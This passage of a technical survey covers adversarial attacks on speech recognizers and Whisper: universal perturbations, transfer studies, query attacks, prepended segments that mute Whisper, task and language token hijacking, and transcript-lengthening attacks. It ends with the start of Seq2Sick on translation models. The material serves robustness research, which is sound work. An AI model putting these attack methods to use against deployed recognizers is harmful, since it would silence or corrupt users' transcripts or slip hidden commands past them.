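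They attacked three small recognizers with nearly the same encoder but different ways of producing text. LAS ("listen, attend and spell") is an encoder-decoder model with attention, a mechanism that selects which parts of the recording to use for each output token. A transducer (RNN-T) processes the recording frame by frame, taking into account the tokens it has already output. The third used CTC, which also works frame by frame but predicts each frame's symbol independently of the others.

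The table gives the relative peak level and the share of 2,620 test recordings that each model transcribed exactly as the target. "Nothing" means an empty transcript.

| Recognizer | Target | Sound added to the speech | Sound played before the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | nothing | −7.7 dB, 99.4% | −30.9 dB, 99.5% |
| LAS | "thank you" | −0.6 dB, 98.7% | −23.5 dB, 99.9% |
| Transducer | nothing | +6.0 dB, 14.7% | −3.5 dB, 41.2% |
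| Transducer | "thank you" | +6.0 dB, 1.9% | −0.2 dB, 35.7% |
| CTC | nothing | +6.0 dB, 3.3% | −4.7 dB, 1.3% |
| CTC | "thank you" | +6.0 dB, 0.0% | −0.3 dB, 0.0% |

The added sounds are very loud. At −0.6 dB, the perturbation's peak is 94% as high as the speech's, and at +6 dB it is twice as high. Listeners would easily hear the change, so these are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The exception is the sound that silences LAS when played first, whose peak is only about 3% as high as the speech's.

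LAS is vulnerable because of its attention, which stayed on the first few seconds of the attacked recordings, where the perturbation was. The decoder wrote the target and then the end symbol, and never used the rest of the recording. The other two models have to process every frame, so a four-second sound overlaid on ten seconds of speech leaves six seconds that they can still transcribe. Against the transducer, the overlaid sound succeeded far less often once a recording was longer than four seconds. A sound played before the speech worked about equally well at any length, and Lu and colleagues suspect that it puts the decoder into a bad internal state before the speech begins. Later researchers used a similar prepended segment to stop Whisper from transcribing.

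Longer and rarer phrases were harder to impose, even on LAS with the sound played first. "To be or not to be" succeeded on 67% of recordings, but adding "that is the question" reduced this to 1.6%. A long sentence about Sisyphus never worked. The target sentences in the Carlini–Wagner attack were often longer than these, so an attacker who doesn't fit the perturbation to each recording loses most of the choice of what the transcript says.

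The ranking of the models changes completely for untargeted attacks. Lu and colleagues applied Neekhara and colleagues' objective to the same three models and got word error rates of 106% on CTC, 88% on the transducer and 76% on LAS. CTC was the most resistant to attacks that force a chosen phrase but made the most errors under the untargeted attack, so which design is most robust depends on the attacker's goal.

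### Do targeted examples transfer?

In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), an overview of attacks on speech systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tested whether targeted audio attacks transfer between models, as image attacks often do. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, varying only the random seed. They chose 98 clips that all nine transcribed correctly and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with 11 target phrases, such as "open the door". They saved both quiet examples that barely worked and louder ones that the attacked copy transcribed with high confidence.

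None of the 17,243 examples transferred. The target phrase did not even appear among the ten most probable transcripts of any other copy. The result was the same for another set of copies trained with identical seeds, and for about 240,000 high-confidence examples made with projected gradient descent. Many of these examples are successive versions of the same attack, and the 17,243 come from only 1,078 combinations of clip and phrase. Zero successes in over a thousand combinations is still strong evidence that this attack doesn't transfer.

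Examples did transfer when the target was almost the same as the original transcript. If a recognizer's best transcript is "Mary had a little lamb", its second choice might be "Mary belittled a lamb". When the target was the second choice, 6.5% of the quiet examples and 40% of the loud ones worked on other copies. With the third choice, the rates were 3% and 31%.

Abdullah and colleagues attribute the failures to small random differences in how graphics processors carry out the training, which give each copy different decision boundaries. This can't be the whole explanation, because image networks also train on graphics processors and attacks on them do transfer.

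In another overview called *SoK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021; not the group that built Metamorph) disagreed with the conclusion. They argued that the examples were over-fitted to peculiarities of one model. An example that survives noise and filtering should depend less on such peculiarities and so be more likely to work on another model. CommanderSong's commands, which its designers had optimized with random noise added, had already transferred from Kaldi to a recognizer from the Chinese company iFlytek. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that this recognizer was a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model.

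To test their idea, Chen and colleagues combined the Carlini–Wagner attack with Yakura and Sakuma's methods for making examples survive playback. They fitted ten everyday commands to the first release of DeepSpeech, using a two-second song clip as the carrier, and saved 150 versions of each. Five of the ten commands transferred to at least one other recognizer. For "where is my car", 141 versions worked on the original model, and 140 of these worked on each of two later releases. A commercial service from Microsoft recognized the command in 120. For "turn off the light", none of the 92 working versions fooled the later releases of DeepSpeech, but 87 fooled the commercial service. Across the five commands that transferred, the service recognized 325 of 439 versions, or 74%.

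The test was easier than the earlier one in several ways. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 4 to 12 dB, so the perturbation had 6% to 41% as much energy as the music. The carrier had no target-length speech for the attack to suppress, and all versions of a command came from one run on one clip. Chen and colleagues also counted a success if the command appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten best transcripts or the commercial service's five best, but this can't explain the disagreement, since Abdullah and colleagues checked the ten best transcripts too.

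Timing may matter as well. Chen and colleagues compared how DeepSpeech spread the letters of "weather" over the frames of different clips. With one- or two-second clips, the timing was close to that of synthetic speech. With four-second clips, the word lasted about twice as long as normal. Two-second clips gave better results than other lengths. Lu and colleagues also noticed that their universal perturbations contained sounds similar to the target phrase. Some perturbations may therefore transfer because they are partly a faint, distorted recording of the command, which any good recognizer could pick up. Chen and colleagues did not test whether people could hear the command too, so it's unclear how many of their examples exploit a difference between recognizers and listeners.

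The two sets of experiments are compatible. Perturbations fitted closely to one copy of DeepSpeech do not transfer, while loud perturbations made robust to distortion sometimes do. The second result refutes the claim that gradient-based attacks cannot transfer between speech recognizers, but it does not show that quiet attacks can transfer or that an attacker can make them transfer for an arbitrary sentence.

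### Why sentences transfer badly

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues changed one part of a recognizer at a time to find out what prevents transfer. They first tried this on DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they removed. They then built a much smaller recognizer, with about 250,000 parameters, that recognized only the spoken digits one to nine. They trained five copies and made 4,050 targeted examples in which the attacked copy had over 99% confidence. When they tested each example on the other four copies, 42% transferred on average.

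| Change to the digit recognizer | Examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Trainable layers instead of the cepstrum computation | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole clip instead of one character per frame | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits per clip instead of one | 4% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits instead of audio | 19% |

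The last row suggests that sound itself is not the obstacle to transfer. When Abdullah and colleagues unrolled pictures into long vectors and fed them to the same kind of model, attacks transferred less often than on audio. The comparison is a little artificial, because the model treats each picture as a waveform and computes its frequency content. The 99% for single labels is still good evidence that the output matters most.

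If each digit had a 42% chance of transferring independently of the others, all four would transfer 3% of the time ($0.42^4\approx0.03$), close to the observed 4%. For a ten-word sentence, the same calculation gives about one in 6,000, before allowing for a larger vocabulary. Untargeted attacks, such as Liao and colleagues' resynthesized speech, don't need every word to come out as planned, which partly explains why they transfer more easily.

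Abdullah and colleagues expected real recognizers to remain resistant, because the parts that hinder transfer also make recognizers accurate. That assumption was already becoming less safe, since Wav2Vec2, for example, computes no cepstrum and has no recurrent layer.

### Recognizers with the same pre-training

In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) compared seven recognizers trained on LibriSpeech. Two were encoder-decoder models, one built from LSTMs (a common kind of recurrent network) and one from Transformers, which use attention throughout. Two more used the encoders of these models with CTC decoding. The other three were versions of Wav2Vec2.

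The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack made every Transformer and Wav2Vec2 model produce the target sentence for all 100 test clips, at signal-to-noise ratios of 32 to 40 dB. Attacks on the LSTM models needed louder perturbations and succeeded less often, on 91% of clips for the CTC version (at 23 dB) and 66% for the encoder-decoder version (at 14 dB). But with untargeted projected gradient descent, the Transformers were harder to attack than the LSTMs. Olivier and Raj could not fully explain the reversal, but they suspect that the greater depth of encoder-decoder models makes their gradients less useful to some attacks, which would make a model look more robust than it is.

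They then tested transfer between selected pairs. The table gives word error rates, so a successful attack scores high in the untargeted column and low in the targeted column.

| Fitted to | Tested on | Untargeted: errors against the speech | Targeted: errors against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, CTC | LSTM, encoder-decoder | 121% | 86% |
| Transformer, CTC | LSTM, encoder-decoder | 14% | 96% |
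| LSTM, CTC | Transformer, encoder-decoder | 34% | 108% |
| Wav2Vec2 base, 960 hours | Wav2Vec2 base, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
| Wav2Vec2 base, 100 hours | Wav2Vec2 base, 960 hours | 84% | 61% |
| Wav2Vec2 base, 960 hours | Wav2Vec2 large | 46% | 91% |
| Wav2Vec2 large | Wav2Vec2 base, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |

The first pair shares an encoder, which explains why the untargeted attack worked so well there, but the targeted attack still failed to transfer. Between the two base versions of Wav2Vec2, it transferred partially, with about half the target words transcribed correctly. That is well short of producing a chosen sentence, but Olivier and Raj knew of no earlier targeted attack that had transferred between speech recognizers, although Chen and colleagues had reported one the year before.

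Developers first pre-train Wav2Vec2 models on recordings without transcripts, then fine-tune them on transcribed speech. During the self-supervised pre-training, the network learns to match its description of each short stretch of sound to a second description that takes the surrounding sound into account. The two base versions started from the same pre-trained network, so their similarity is unsurprising. The large version has a different design and initial weights, yet examples fitted to it still partly worked on a base version. Olivier and Raj therefore attribute part of the transfer to the architecture and the pre-training.

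An attacker may not even need a finished recognizer. Olivier and Raj took the public pre-trained base network, before any fine-tuning for speech recognition, and looked for a perturbation that changed its description $c$ of the sound as much as possible:

$$\text{maximize } \|c(x+\delta)-c(x)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon$$

This formula contains no transcript. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the perturbed audio raised the word error rate from 4% to 96% for one fine-tuned base version and from 6% to 82% for the other. For the large version, the rate rose only from 3% to 10%. A company that fine-tunes a public network and keeps the result secret may therefore still give attackers most of what they need. *TransferBreaker* (2026) presents a defence against transfer to fine-tuned recognizers.

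These comparisons do not separate the effect of pre-training from that of architecture, since the table has no pair of Transformers without pre-training. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) investigated this with an ablation study and identified self-supervised learning as the main cause. They also extended the finding of targeted transfer to HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM. Hadi Abdullah had led both studies that found transfer so difficult.

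### Attacks that only query the recognizer

If no suitable substitute model exists, an attacker can learn from the target's own answers. When the target returns a numerical score for the transcript, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one sample slightly and measuring the difference in loss:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{\ell(x+h e_i)-\ell(x)}{h}$$

where $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ changes only sample $i$. For a three-second clip with 48,000 samples, one such estimate takes 48,001 queries, and a thousand optimization steps would take 48 million. Estimating the slope in a few random directions is much cheaper but gives a noisier result.

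An evolutionary search, such as Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm, needs no gradients, only a score for each random variant of a clip. If the recognizer returns only its final text, gradient estimates are nearly always zero, because a tiny change to the clip rarely changes the text. An evolutionary search can still rank variants by how close their text is to the target, but many variants will tie. Akagaki and colleagues' physics-in-the-loop attack works under this restriction.

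In their 2020 overview, Abdullah and colleagues wrote that query attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries to produce one adversarial clip. Commercial services usually charge for each query. By then, no attack had made a recognizer output a whole sentence of the attacker's choice in a strict black-box setting, and the one that came closest needed the recognizer's output probabilities.

Two years later, Olivier and Raj ran Alzantot and colleagues' algorithm on their seven full-sized recognizers. They only tried to cause errors, because forcing the models to output a chosen sentence would have been too difficult. After 2,000 iterations, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, word error rates had risen from 3–6% to 11–25%. On the same models, attacks using gradients from a related network caused far more errors with less noise, as the Wav2Vec2 pairs show.

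Some black-box attacks need fewer than 15 queries and a few seconds, according to the 2020 overview, because they target the recognizer's signal processing and not its neural network. They can make noise that a recognizer transcribes as a chosen command, or clean-sounding speech that it transcribes wrongly, but nobody had used them to make clean-sounding speech that it transcribes as a chosen sentence. One of them, the Kenansville attack, removes the weakest frequency components of a recording. Its designers reported success against several recognizers, but Olivier and Raj found that it barely affected theirs unless the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 20 dB, where people could easily hear the change. They suggest it may work best on recordings that are already hard to recognize.

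### Perturbations that protect speech

The same methods can protect people from eavesdroppers who record their calls and transcribe them automatically. *Whispering Under the Eaves*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, perturbs speech so that an eavesdropper's recognizer fails. The researchers tested the method against commercial recognizers and ones based on language models.

Protecting a live call from an eavesdropper's speech recognizer takes a perturbation that is universal, because the speaker can't wait for an optimizer to process each sentence, and that transfers between models, because the speaker doesn't know which recognizer the eavesdropper uses. But the perturbation only has to make the transcript wrong, and untargeted errors transfer best to new recordings and new models.

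But the speaker needs a higher success rate than an attacker whose hidden command may need to work only once, because a single correctly transcribed sentence can reveal a secret. At its loudest, Neekhara and colleagues' perturbation still left 37% of clips with a character error rate of 50% or less on the WaveNet recognizer. An eavesdropper who keeps the recording can also try several recognizers or remove some of the noise before transcribing it.

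A high error rate doesn't guarantee privacy either. In one example from Lu and colleagues' untargeted attack on LAS, the speaker says "i really liked that account of himself better than anything else he said". Most of the transcript is nonsense, but the last four words are intact. If those four words had been a name or an address, the perturbation would have failed to protect the speaker.

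## Attacks on Whisper and other large encoder-decoder recognizers

OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 after training it on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, more than 200 times as much as Mozilla used for the first release of DeepSpeech. Whisper works well on noisy and unfamiliar kinds of recordings, so researchers soon tested whether it was also robust to adversarial perturbations. It is an encoder-decoder model, like Lingvo and LAS, but it also handles many languages and multiple tasks. Its decoder and the settings that control it give attackers options that DeepSpeech does not.

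### How Whisper turns sound into text

Whisper first converts audio into a log-mel spectrogram, which records the strength of the sound in each frequency band over time. It works on 30-second chunks and pads shorter recordings to that length. The encoder can relate any moment in the chunk to any other. Whisper comes in five sizes: tiny (39 million parameters), base (74 million), small (244 million), medium (769 million) and large (1.55 billion). All but the largest also come in an English-only version, marked ".en".

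Unlike DeepSpeech, Whisper generates the transcript one token at a time, conditioning each token on the earlier ones. Before the first word, its decoder receives control tokens for the start, the language, and the task, which is either transcription or translation into English. The English-only versions receive only the start token. The probability of each generated token also depends on the audio and on the control tokens, written $c$ below. Whisper stops when it generates an end-of-text control token.

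An attacker can target any of these control tokens. A wrong language or task token affects the whole transcript, and the end-of-text token determines its length. In DeepSpeech, the length of the recording limits the length of the text, but Whisper can output nothing for a long recording or hundreds of tokens for a short one.

### Random noise and chosen noise

Olivier and Raj, in *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), carried out the first investigation a few weeks after Whisper's release. Their untargeted attack was white-box and used projected gradient descent. These are the results for the largest model:

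| Noise added to the speech | Signal-to-noise ratio | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.6% |
| Adversarial | 40 dB | 34.1% |
| Adversarial | 35 dB | 45.3% |
| White noise | 0 dB | 32.6% |

White noise at 0 dB, which has as much energy as the speech, caused about as many errors as adversarial noise at 40 dB, which has one ten-thousandth of the speech's energy. Training on vast amounts of varied audio had made Whisper robust to random noise but not to noise that an attacker chooses. Random noise rarely points in the few directions that change the output most, so a model can do well on noisy recordings without learning to resist changes in those directions.

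Larger versions of Whisper are harder to attack. In *MORE*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked all five sizes with projected gradient descent, using 500 LibriSpeech clips and a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB. The word error rate was 93% for tiny, 89% for base, 75% for small, 65% for medium and 33% for large. The rate for large is lower than the 45.3% that Olivier and Raj found at the same noise level. Part of the gap may come from how Gao and colleagues count errors. They cut each transcript to the length of the reference and cap the rate at 100%, so extra text at the end does not count.

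### Why the first token needs extra weight

Olivier and Raj also made Whisper output a sentence of their choice. The usual loss, the negative log-probability of the target, is a sum with one term for each token. Each term is computed as if all earlier tokens matched the target. This makes later tokens easy, because a decoder that has written "open the" is likely to continue with "door" even if the audio provides little evidence for it. The first token has no earlier words to make it likely, so the perturbation alone has to make the decoder choose it.

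Suppose the target has ten tokens and the altered audio gives the first a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.9. The average loss per token is about 0.33. It would be the same if every token had a probability of 0.72, and greedy decoding would then produce the whole target. But with 0.1 for the first token, the decoder will probably start with a different word. The 0.9s then no longer apply, because they assumed a correct beginning. The loss gives little sign of this difference, so Olivier and Raj put extra weight on the first token:

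$$\ell=-w\log p(y_1\mid x+\delta,c)-\sum_{m\ge 2}\log p(y_m\mid x+\delta,c,y_1,\dots,y_{m-1}),\qquad w>1$$

Carlini and Wagner had given each frame its own weight for a similar reason.

Olivier and Raj's experiment shows that an attack can make Whisper output a sentence the attacker chose. The attack succeeded on 53% to 100% of clips, depending on the model, but these rates are imprecise because there were only 17 clips. The 53% represents nine successes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 77%, and even 17 successes out of 17 are compatible with a true rate of about 80%. The noise levels for the two largest models are also unclear. Olivier and Raj count an attack as successful only if its signal-to-noise ratio is above 30 dB, but they report averages of 29.5 dB for medium and 26.6 dB for large, possibly because the averages include failed attempts.

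### Confusing the language and the task

If the user does not specify a language, a multilingual Whisper model identifies it from the audio and generates the matching control token. An attacker can spoil the transcript by attacking this step alone. This is much like attacking an image classifier, because the output is one label from a fixed list and the perturbation doesn't have to control any of the words. Given the wrong language token, the decoder processes the speech as if it were in another language.

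When Olivier and Raj fooled the language detector in this way, the word error rate rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian. Users who know which language to expect can easily avoid this weakness by setting the language manually, since Whisper then does not need to run the detector.

The same kind of attack can override the task token. In *Controlling Whisper* (2024), Raina and Gales developed universal attacks that make Whisper translate speech when the user has asked for a transcript. The output may be an accurate translation, so a check for nonsense could miss the attack.

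### A sound that means "end of text"

Lu and colleagues had found in 2021 that a four-second sound played before the speech could make LAS output nothing. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, did the same to Whisper with a segment of only 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples. Whisper writes nothing if its first token is the end-of-text token, so they looked for one segment $a$ that makes this token as probable as possible across a whole set of recordings:

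$$\text{maximize }\prod_{j=1}^{J}P\big(y_1=\text{end}\mid a\oplus x^{(j)},\,c\big)\quad\text{subject to }\|a\|_\infty\le 0.02$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins two recordings end to end. The segment thus acts as an audio version of a token that no person can pronounce. The attack is white-box, and the attacker fits a separate segment to each model. Raina and colleagues fitted the segments on 5.3 hours of LibriSpeech and tested them on a different 5.1 hours. On one data-centre graphics card, fitting took about half an hour for the tiny model and more than eight hours for the medium model.

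Across eight Whisper models, the adversarial segments produced empty transcripts for between 97.8% and 99.7% of the unseen LibriSpeech clips. The average transcript shrank from nearly 18 words to less than one. A random segment of the same length had no effect. Raina and colleagues also ruled out Whisper's built-in speech detection as the cause. They did not test Whisper large.

The segments remained effective on other English recordings (talks, television programmes and volunteers reading sentences) but were less reliable when Whisper translated speech in other languages into English. The table covers the four multilingual models.

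| Model | Silenced, LibriSpeech | Silenced, worst of three other English collections | Silenced, translation from four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.6% | 99.0% | 94–99.9% |
| Base | 99.5% | 97.4% | 8–73% |
| Small | 98.7% | 93.5% | 39–66% |
| Medium | 97.8% | 95.2% | 11–51% |

The translation test changed the task and the spoken language at the same time. It cannot show which of the two weakened the attack.

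On LibriSpeech, the attack failed mostly on long recordings. For Whisper medium, the clips it silenced had 17 words on average and those it failed to silence had 43. For Whisper tiny, the figures were 18 and 75. Even when the attack failed, Whisper left out much of the speech. The average transcript of these clips fell from 43 to 25 words on medium and from 75 to 11 on tiny, and nearly all the errors were missing words.

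Raina and colleagues measured how strongly the probability of the first token depended on each part of the audio. On medium, the gradient was about 24 times as large for the segment as for the speech when the attack worked, but 2.6 times as large for the speech as for the segment when it failed. This fits the idea that the segment has to outweigh the speech's influence on the first token, and that this is harder in a longer recording.

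Audibility is harder to judge. A cap of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1 allows amplitudes of up to 655 in 16-bit audio. If the speech peaks at 10,000, a segment at that cap peaks about 24 dB below it. That is louder than the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation, and there is no speech at that moment to mask it. Raina and colleagues expect the segment to sound like static and rely on its short duration to avoid suspicion, but they ran no listening test. Listeners may well mistake a brief burst of static at the start of a recording for a microphone being switched on, but that would not make it inaudible.

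### Why the segment works on only one model

A segment fitted to tiny silenced none of the clips on base, small or medium, and a segment fitted to medium silenced none on the smaller models. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end-of-text token having no sound. Tokens for ordinary words have to match the same sounds in every model, but the end-of-text token doesn't, so it can sit anywhere among the other tokens in each model.

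The vectors that the models use to represent tokens give some evidence for this. In all four sizes, the tokens closest to "zoo" include "Z", "j" and "ch". The tokens closest to the end-of-text token include "Male" and "Pro" in tiny but "Everyone" and "sound" in medium.

Raina and colleagues tested this idea numerically by measuring how much a token's position relative to the word tokens shifts from one model to another. They expected a shared segment to exist if the shift for the end-of-text token was no more than two standard deviations above the average shift for word tokens. By their own figures, four of the six pairs of multilingual models pass this test, but a segment fitted to one model still never worked on the other, so the explanation is incomplete. A shared segment might exist for these pairs, but optimizing on only one model might produce a different segment.

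Fitting a segment to several models at once helped a little. One segment fitted to tiny.en, base.en and small.en silenced over 98% of clips on the first two and none on the third. An attacker who doesn't know which version of Whisper a service runs would therefore have to guess or try several segments.

### Quieter segments and partial suppression

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tried to make the segment less noticeable. They attacked tiny.en and small.en and tested on 250 clips from recorded talks. With the amplitude cap at 0.005, a quarter of the original (12 dB quieter), a 0.64-second segment still silenced all clips on tiny.en and 98% on small.en. Halving the cap to 0.0025 reduced these rates to 74% and 9%. The segment worked best at the start of the recording. When they inserted it half a second in, it silenced fewer than 10% of clips on either model.

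They then relaxed the goal. The original attack rewards the end-of-text token only if it comes first. Partial suppression rewards it at any of the first few positions:

$$\text{maximize }\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log P\big(y_t=\text{end}\mid a\oplus x^{(i)},\,c,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of positions that count for clip $i$. The idea is that a transcript that breaks off after two or three words is nearly as useless as an empty one, and an attacker who accepts either may need less noise. With the cap at 0.005, the two goals gave these shares of completely silenced clips:

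| Model | Segment length | Original goal | Relaxed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | 0.3 s | 38% | 88% |
| tiny.en | 0.4 s | 80% | 98% |
| small.en | 0.3 s | 69% | 0% |
| small.en | 0.4 s | 95% | 0% |

On tiny.en, the relaxed goal produced complete silence more often than the goal that requires it. On small.en, it never produced complete silence and hardly changed the word error rate. Wong and Shen say that the optimization for small.en did not converge within their time limit, and they ran most experiments only once. The improvement may therefore be real for the smallest model, but there is no evidence yet that it extends to larger ones.

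Their word error rates are also hard to interpret. Without any attack, the rate was already 34% to 37% in most of the tests, whereas Raina and colleagues measured about 4% to 6% for Whisper models on a later release of the same collection of talks. Scoring that counted differences in punctuation or capitalization as errors might explain the gap. At the quietest setting that Wong and Shen recommend for tiny.en, they report a word error rate of 97%, which is hard to reconcile with transcripts that kept about 90% of their usual length and a BLEU score that fell only from 0.65 to 0.56. The shares of empty transcripts are safer evidence because they don't depend on the scoring.

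Neither version of the attack transferred between tiny.en and small.en, which agrees with the earlier result. A low-pass filter reduced the original attack's effect on tiny.en.

### Transcripts that do not stop

An attacker can also lower the probability of the end-of-text token so that Whisper keeps decoding. This wastes computing time, which matters for live captions or a service that handles many users at once. SlothSpeech did this in 2023 but left much of the transcript correct. Gao and colleagues designed MORE, a white-box attack that aims to make the transcript both wrong and very long. It fits a separate perturbation to each clip.

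The two aims are hard to pursue together. Any wrong word achieves the first aim, so many tokens contribute to its gradient. The second aim depends mostly on one token at one position, and its gradient is usually much weaker. Gao and colleagues therefore optimize in two stages. The first lowers the probability of the correct transcript, and the second continues from the resulting perturbation using two losses.

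One of them discourages the end-of-text token at the final position $L$ and encourages the runner-up $z$, the most probable alternative:

$$\ell_{\text{end}}=P_L(\text{end})-P_L(z)$$

The other loss pushes the decoder toward a target text, which the attacker makes by removing the end-of-text token from Whisper's current output and repeating the text once. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker doubles the new output in the same way. Starting from 20 tokens, four doublings give 320. This works because decoders of this type are prone to loops. Once a sentence appears in the output, it becomes more likely to be repeated, and each repetition strengthens the effect.

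The table shows results on LibriSpeech at 35 dB. Each cell gives the word error rate, then the average transcript length in tokens. Without an attack, transcripts averaged about 22 tokens.

| Whisper model | Projected gradient descent | SlothSpeech | MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 93%, 35 | 47%, 119 | 91%, 296 |
| Base | 89%, 32 | 55%, 156 | 88%, 300 |
| Small | 75%, 28 | 38%, 110 | 74%, 214 |
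| Medium | 65%, 27 | 31%, 82 | 64%, 234 |
| Large | 33%, 22 | 34%, 80 | 54%, 301 |

Whisper's size protects it much less against attacks that lengthen transcripts than against attacks that cause wrong words. The large model made far fewer errors than the tiny model under every attack except SlothSpeech, which had a modest effect, but both produced equally long transcripts under MORE. Gao and colleagues estimate that the extra tokens multiply the computation by about 10 to 14. The maximum transcript length that a program allows limits the damage.

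In one example, the speaker says that the Roman type of several printers "is similar in character", but Whisper's transcript of the attacked clip repeats "and her voice" more than 100 times.

Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. They do not name the model they used for this test, but the figures match those for the tiny model on LJ-Speech, a collection of sentences read by one speaker. Removing the doubling loss cut the average transcript from 297 tokens to 121, while removing the end-of-text loss cut it only to 234, so the doubling loss contributes more to the attack.

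With the doubling loss alone, transcripts averaged 270 tokens but had a word error rate of only 7%, compared with 5% for clean speech. Because this score ignores any text beyond the length of the reference, the result means that Whisper transcribed the sentence almost correctly and then kept writing. The extra text would be obvious to anyone reading captions, and the transcript would cost a service that pays for computing time as much as a wrong one of the same length.

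It is unclear why MORE caused many more errors than projected gradient descent on the large model (54% against 33%), when the error rates were almost equal on the other models. MORE's first stage uses the same kind of loss as projected gradient descent, and its second stage aims only to lengthen the transcript. Repetitions that begin early in the transcript could account for the difference, but Gao and colleagues did not run an ablation on the large model. They describe noise at 30 to 35 dB as generally inaudible but did not test it on listeners.

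### Guessing what the speaker will say next

All of these attacks either need the whole recording in advance or ignore what the speaker says. Someone who wants to disrupt live speech recognition can hear only what the speaker has said so far. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to make up for this with a language model that predicts the next words. Their attack is untargeted and works in four steps:

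1. Listen to the first one to four seconds of speech and transcribe them with the recognizer under attack.
2. Have Llama 3 8B, an open language model, continue the transcript by up to 15 tokens.
3. Feed the audio heard so far, its transcript and the predicted words to a network that outputs a three-second perturbation.
4. Scale the perturbation to a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB and add it to the next three seconds of speech.

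The network learned from about 28,500 LibriSpeech clips to generate perturbations that raise the recognizer's CTC loss. The recognizer was a large version of Wav2Vec2, not Whisper. When the network received one second of speech and the perturbation started without delay, the word error rate rose from 2.05% to 35.63%.

That figure depends heavily on the delay. The full pipeline takes about 0.6 seconds on average, so an attacker could not start the perturbation immediately. Xie and colleagues also tested delays of half a second and one second. The table averages their word error rates over the four listening times.

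| Attack on Wav2Vec2 | No delay | 0.5 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| With predicted words | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Same network, audio only | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| With the recognizer's transcript of the upcoming words | 17.9% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| One universal perturbation | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| Projected gradient descent on the whole clip | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

At realistic delays, the text adds only two or three percentage points to what the same network achieves from audio alone. The third row is also evidence against the idea that prediction helps. With no delay, an accurate transcript of the next words helped much less than a guess, although it should help more if the benefit came from knowing those words. Xie and colleagues accept that the text does not need to match what the speaker says. It is unclear why a wrong guess would be more useful, and differences between training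 runs could play a part.

Projected gradient descent used the whole recording but did worse than a network given only the beginning. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign of how useful the text is. It could equally mean that they did not optimize the gradient attack well enough, since an attacker with more information should be able to do at least as well.

### Attacks from other recognizers barely affect Whisper

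Xie and colleagues also tested the perturbations fitted to Wav2Vec2, unchanged, on two other models. On HuBERT, which also uses CTC and similar pre-training, they raised the word error rate from 2% to between 5% and 19%. On Whisper-small, the rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.9%, compared with about 4% for clean speech. It was still no higher than 5.3% when they fitted the network to HuBERT, gave it the recognizer's transcript of the upcoming words, or replaced it with a universal perturbation.

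They offer several possible reasons. Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to override a few seconds of damaged sound, and its encoder sees the clean speech on both sides of the perturbation. It also starts from a spectrogram, while the other two models read raw audio samples. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

The barrier does not hold for every attack or in both directions. Liao and colleagues fitted resynthesized speech to Whisper-small, and it transferred to Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, though their attack altered the whole recording rather than just three seconds of it. The null result on Whisper-small applies to only one kind of transferred perturbation. It does not show how Whisper would do against a live attack fitted to Whisper itself, which Xie and colleagues leave to future work.

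The 2026 experiments mostly test recognizers several years old: Whisper in sizes from tiny to large, Wav2Vec2 from 2020 and HuBERT from 2021. Wong and Shen list turbo, a newer version of Whisper, among the models they did not test.

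## Seq2Sick: the Cheng et al. attack on translation and summarization

The other starting point from 2018 is a white-box attack on text. Cheng and colleagues attacked one model that translates English into German and another that condenses a long news sentence into a short summary. They published the final version of their paper in 2020.

### Two goals for the output

Cheng and colleagues could change the translation of every sentence, but the change might be no more than replacing "a" with "the", so they set two harder goals.

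The non-overlapping attack aims for an output that differs from the original at every position, with a different first word, a different second word and so on.

The keyword attack tries to make the output contain words the attacker chooses, in any order and at any position. For example, the German translation of "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order" contains "hilft" (helps). If the attacker could make the model output "verhaftet" (arrests) instead, the translation would report an arrest. This is a targeted attack, but it restricts the output less than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which specifies the entire sentence.

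### The two losses

Let $z_t^{(y)}$ be the decoder's raw score for word $y$ at output position $t$, and let $s_t$ be the word at that position in the original output, which has $M$ words. The loss for the non-overlapping attack is

$$L_{\text{diff}}=\sum_{t=1}^{M}\max\Big\{-\epsilon,\;z_t^{(s_t)}-\max_{y\neq s_t}z_t^{(y)}\Big\}$$

Suppose the original word scores 7 at some position and the best alternative scores 5. The term for that position is 2, and the optimizer lowers it by moving the alternative's score above the original word's. This is a hinge loss, like the one Carlini and Wagner used for their quieter audio examples, except that the term stops falling only when the alternative's score is higher by a margin $\epsilon$.

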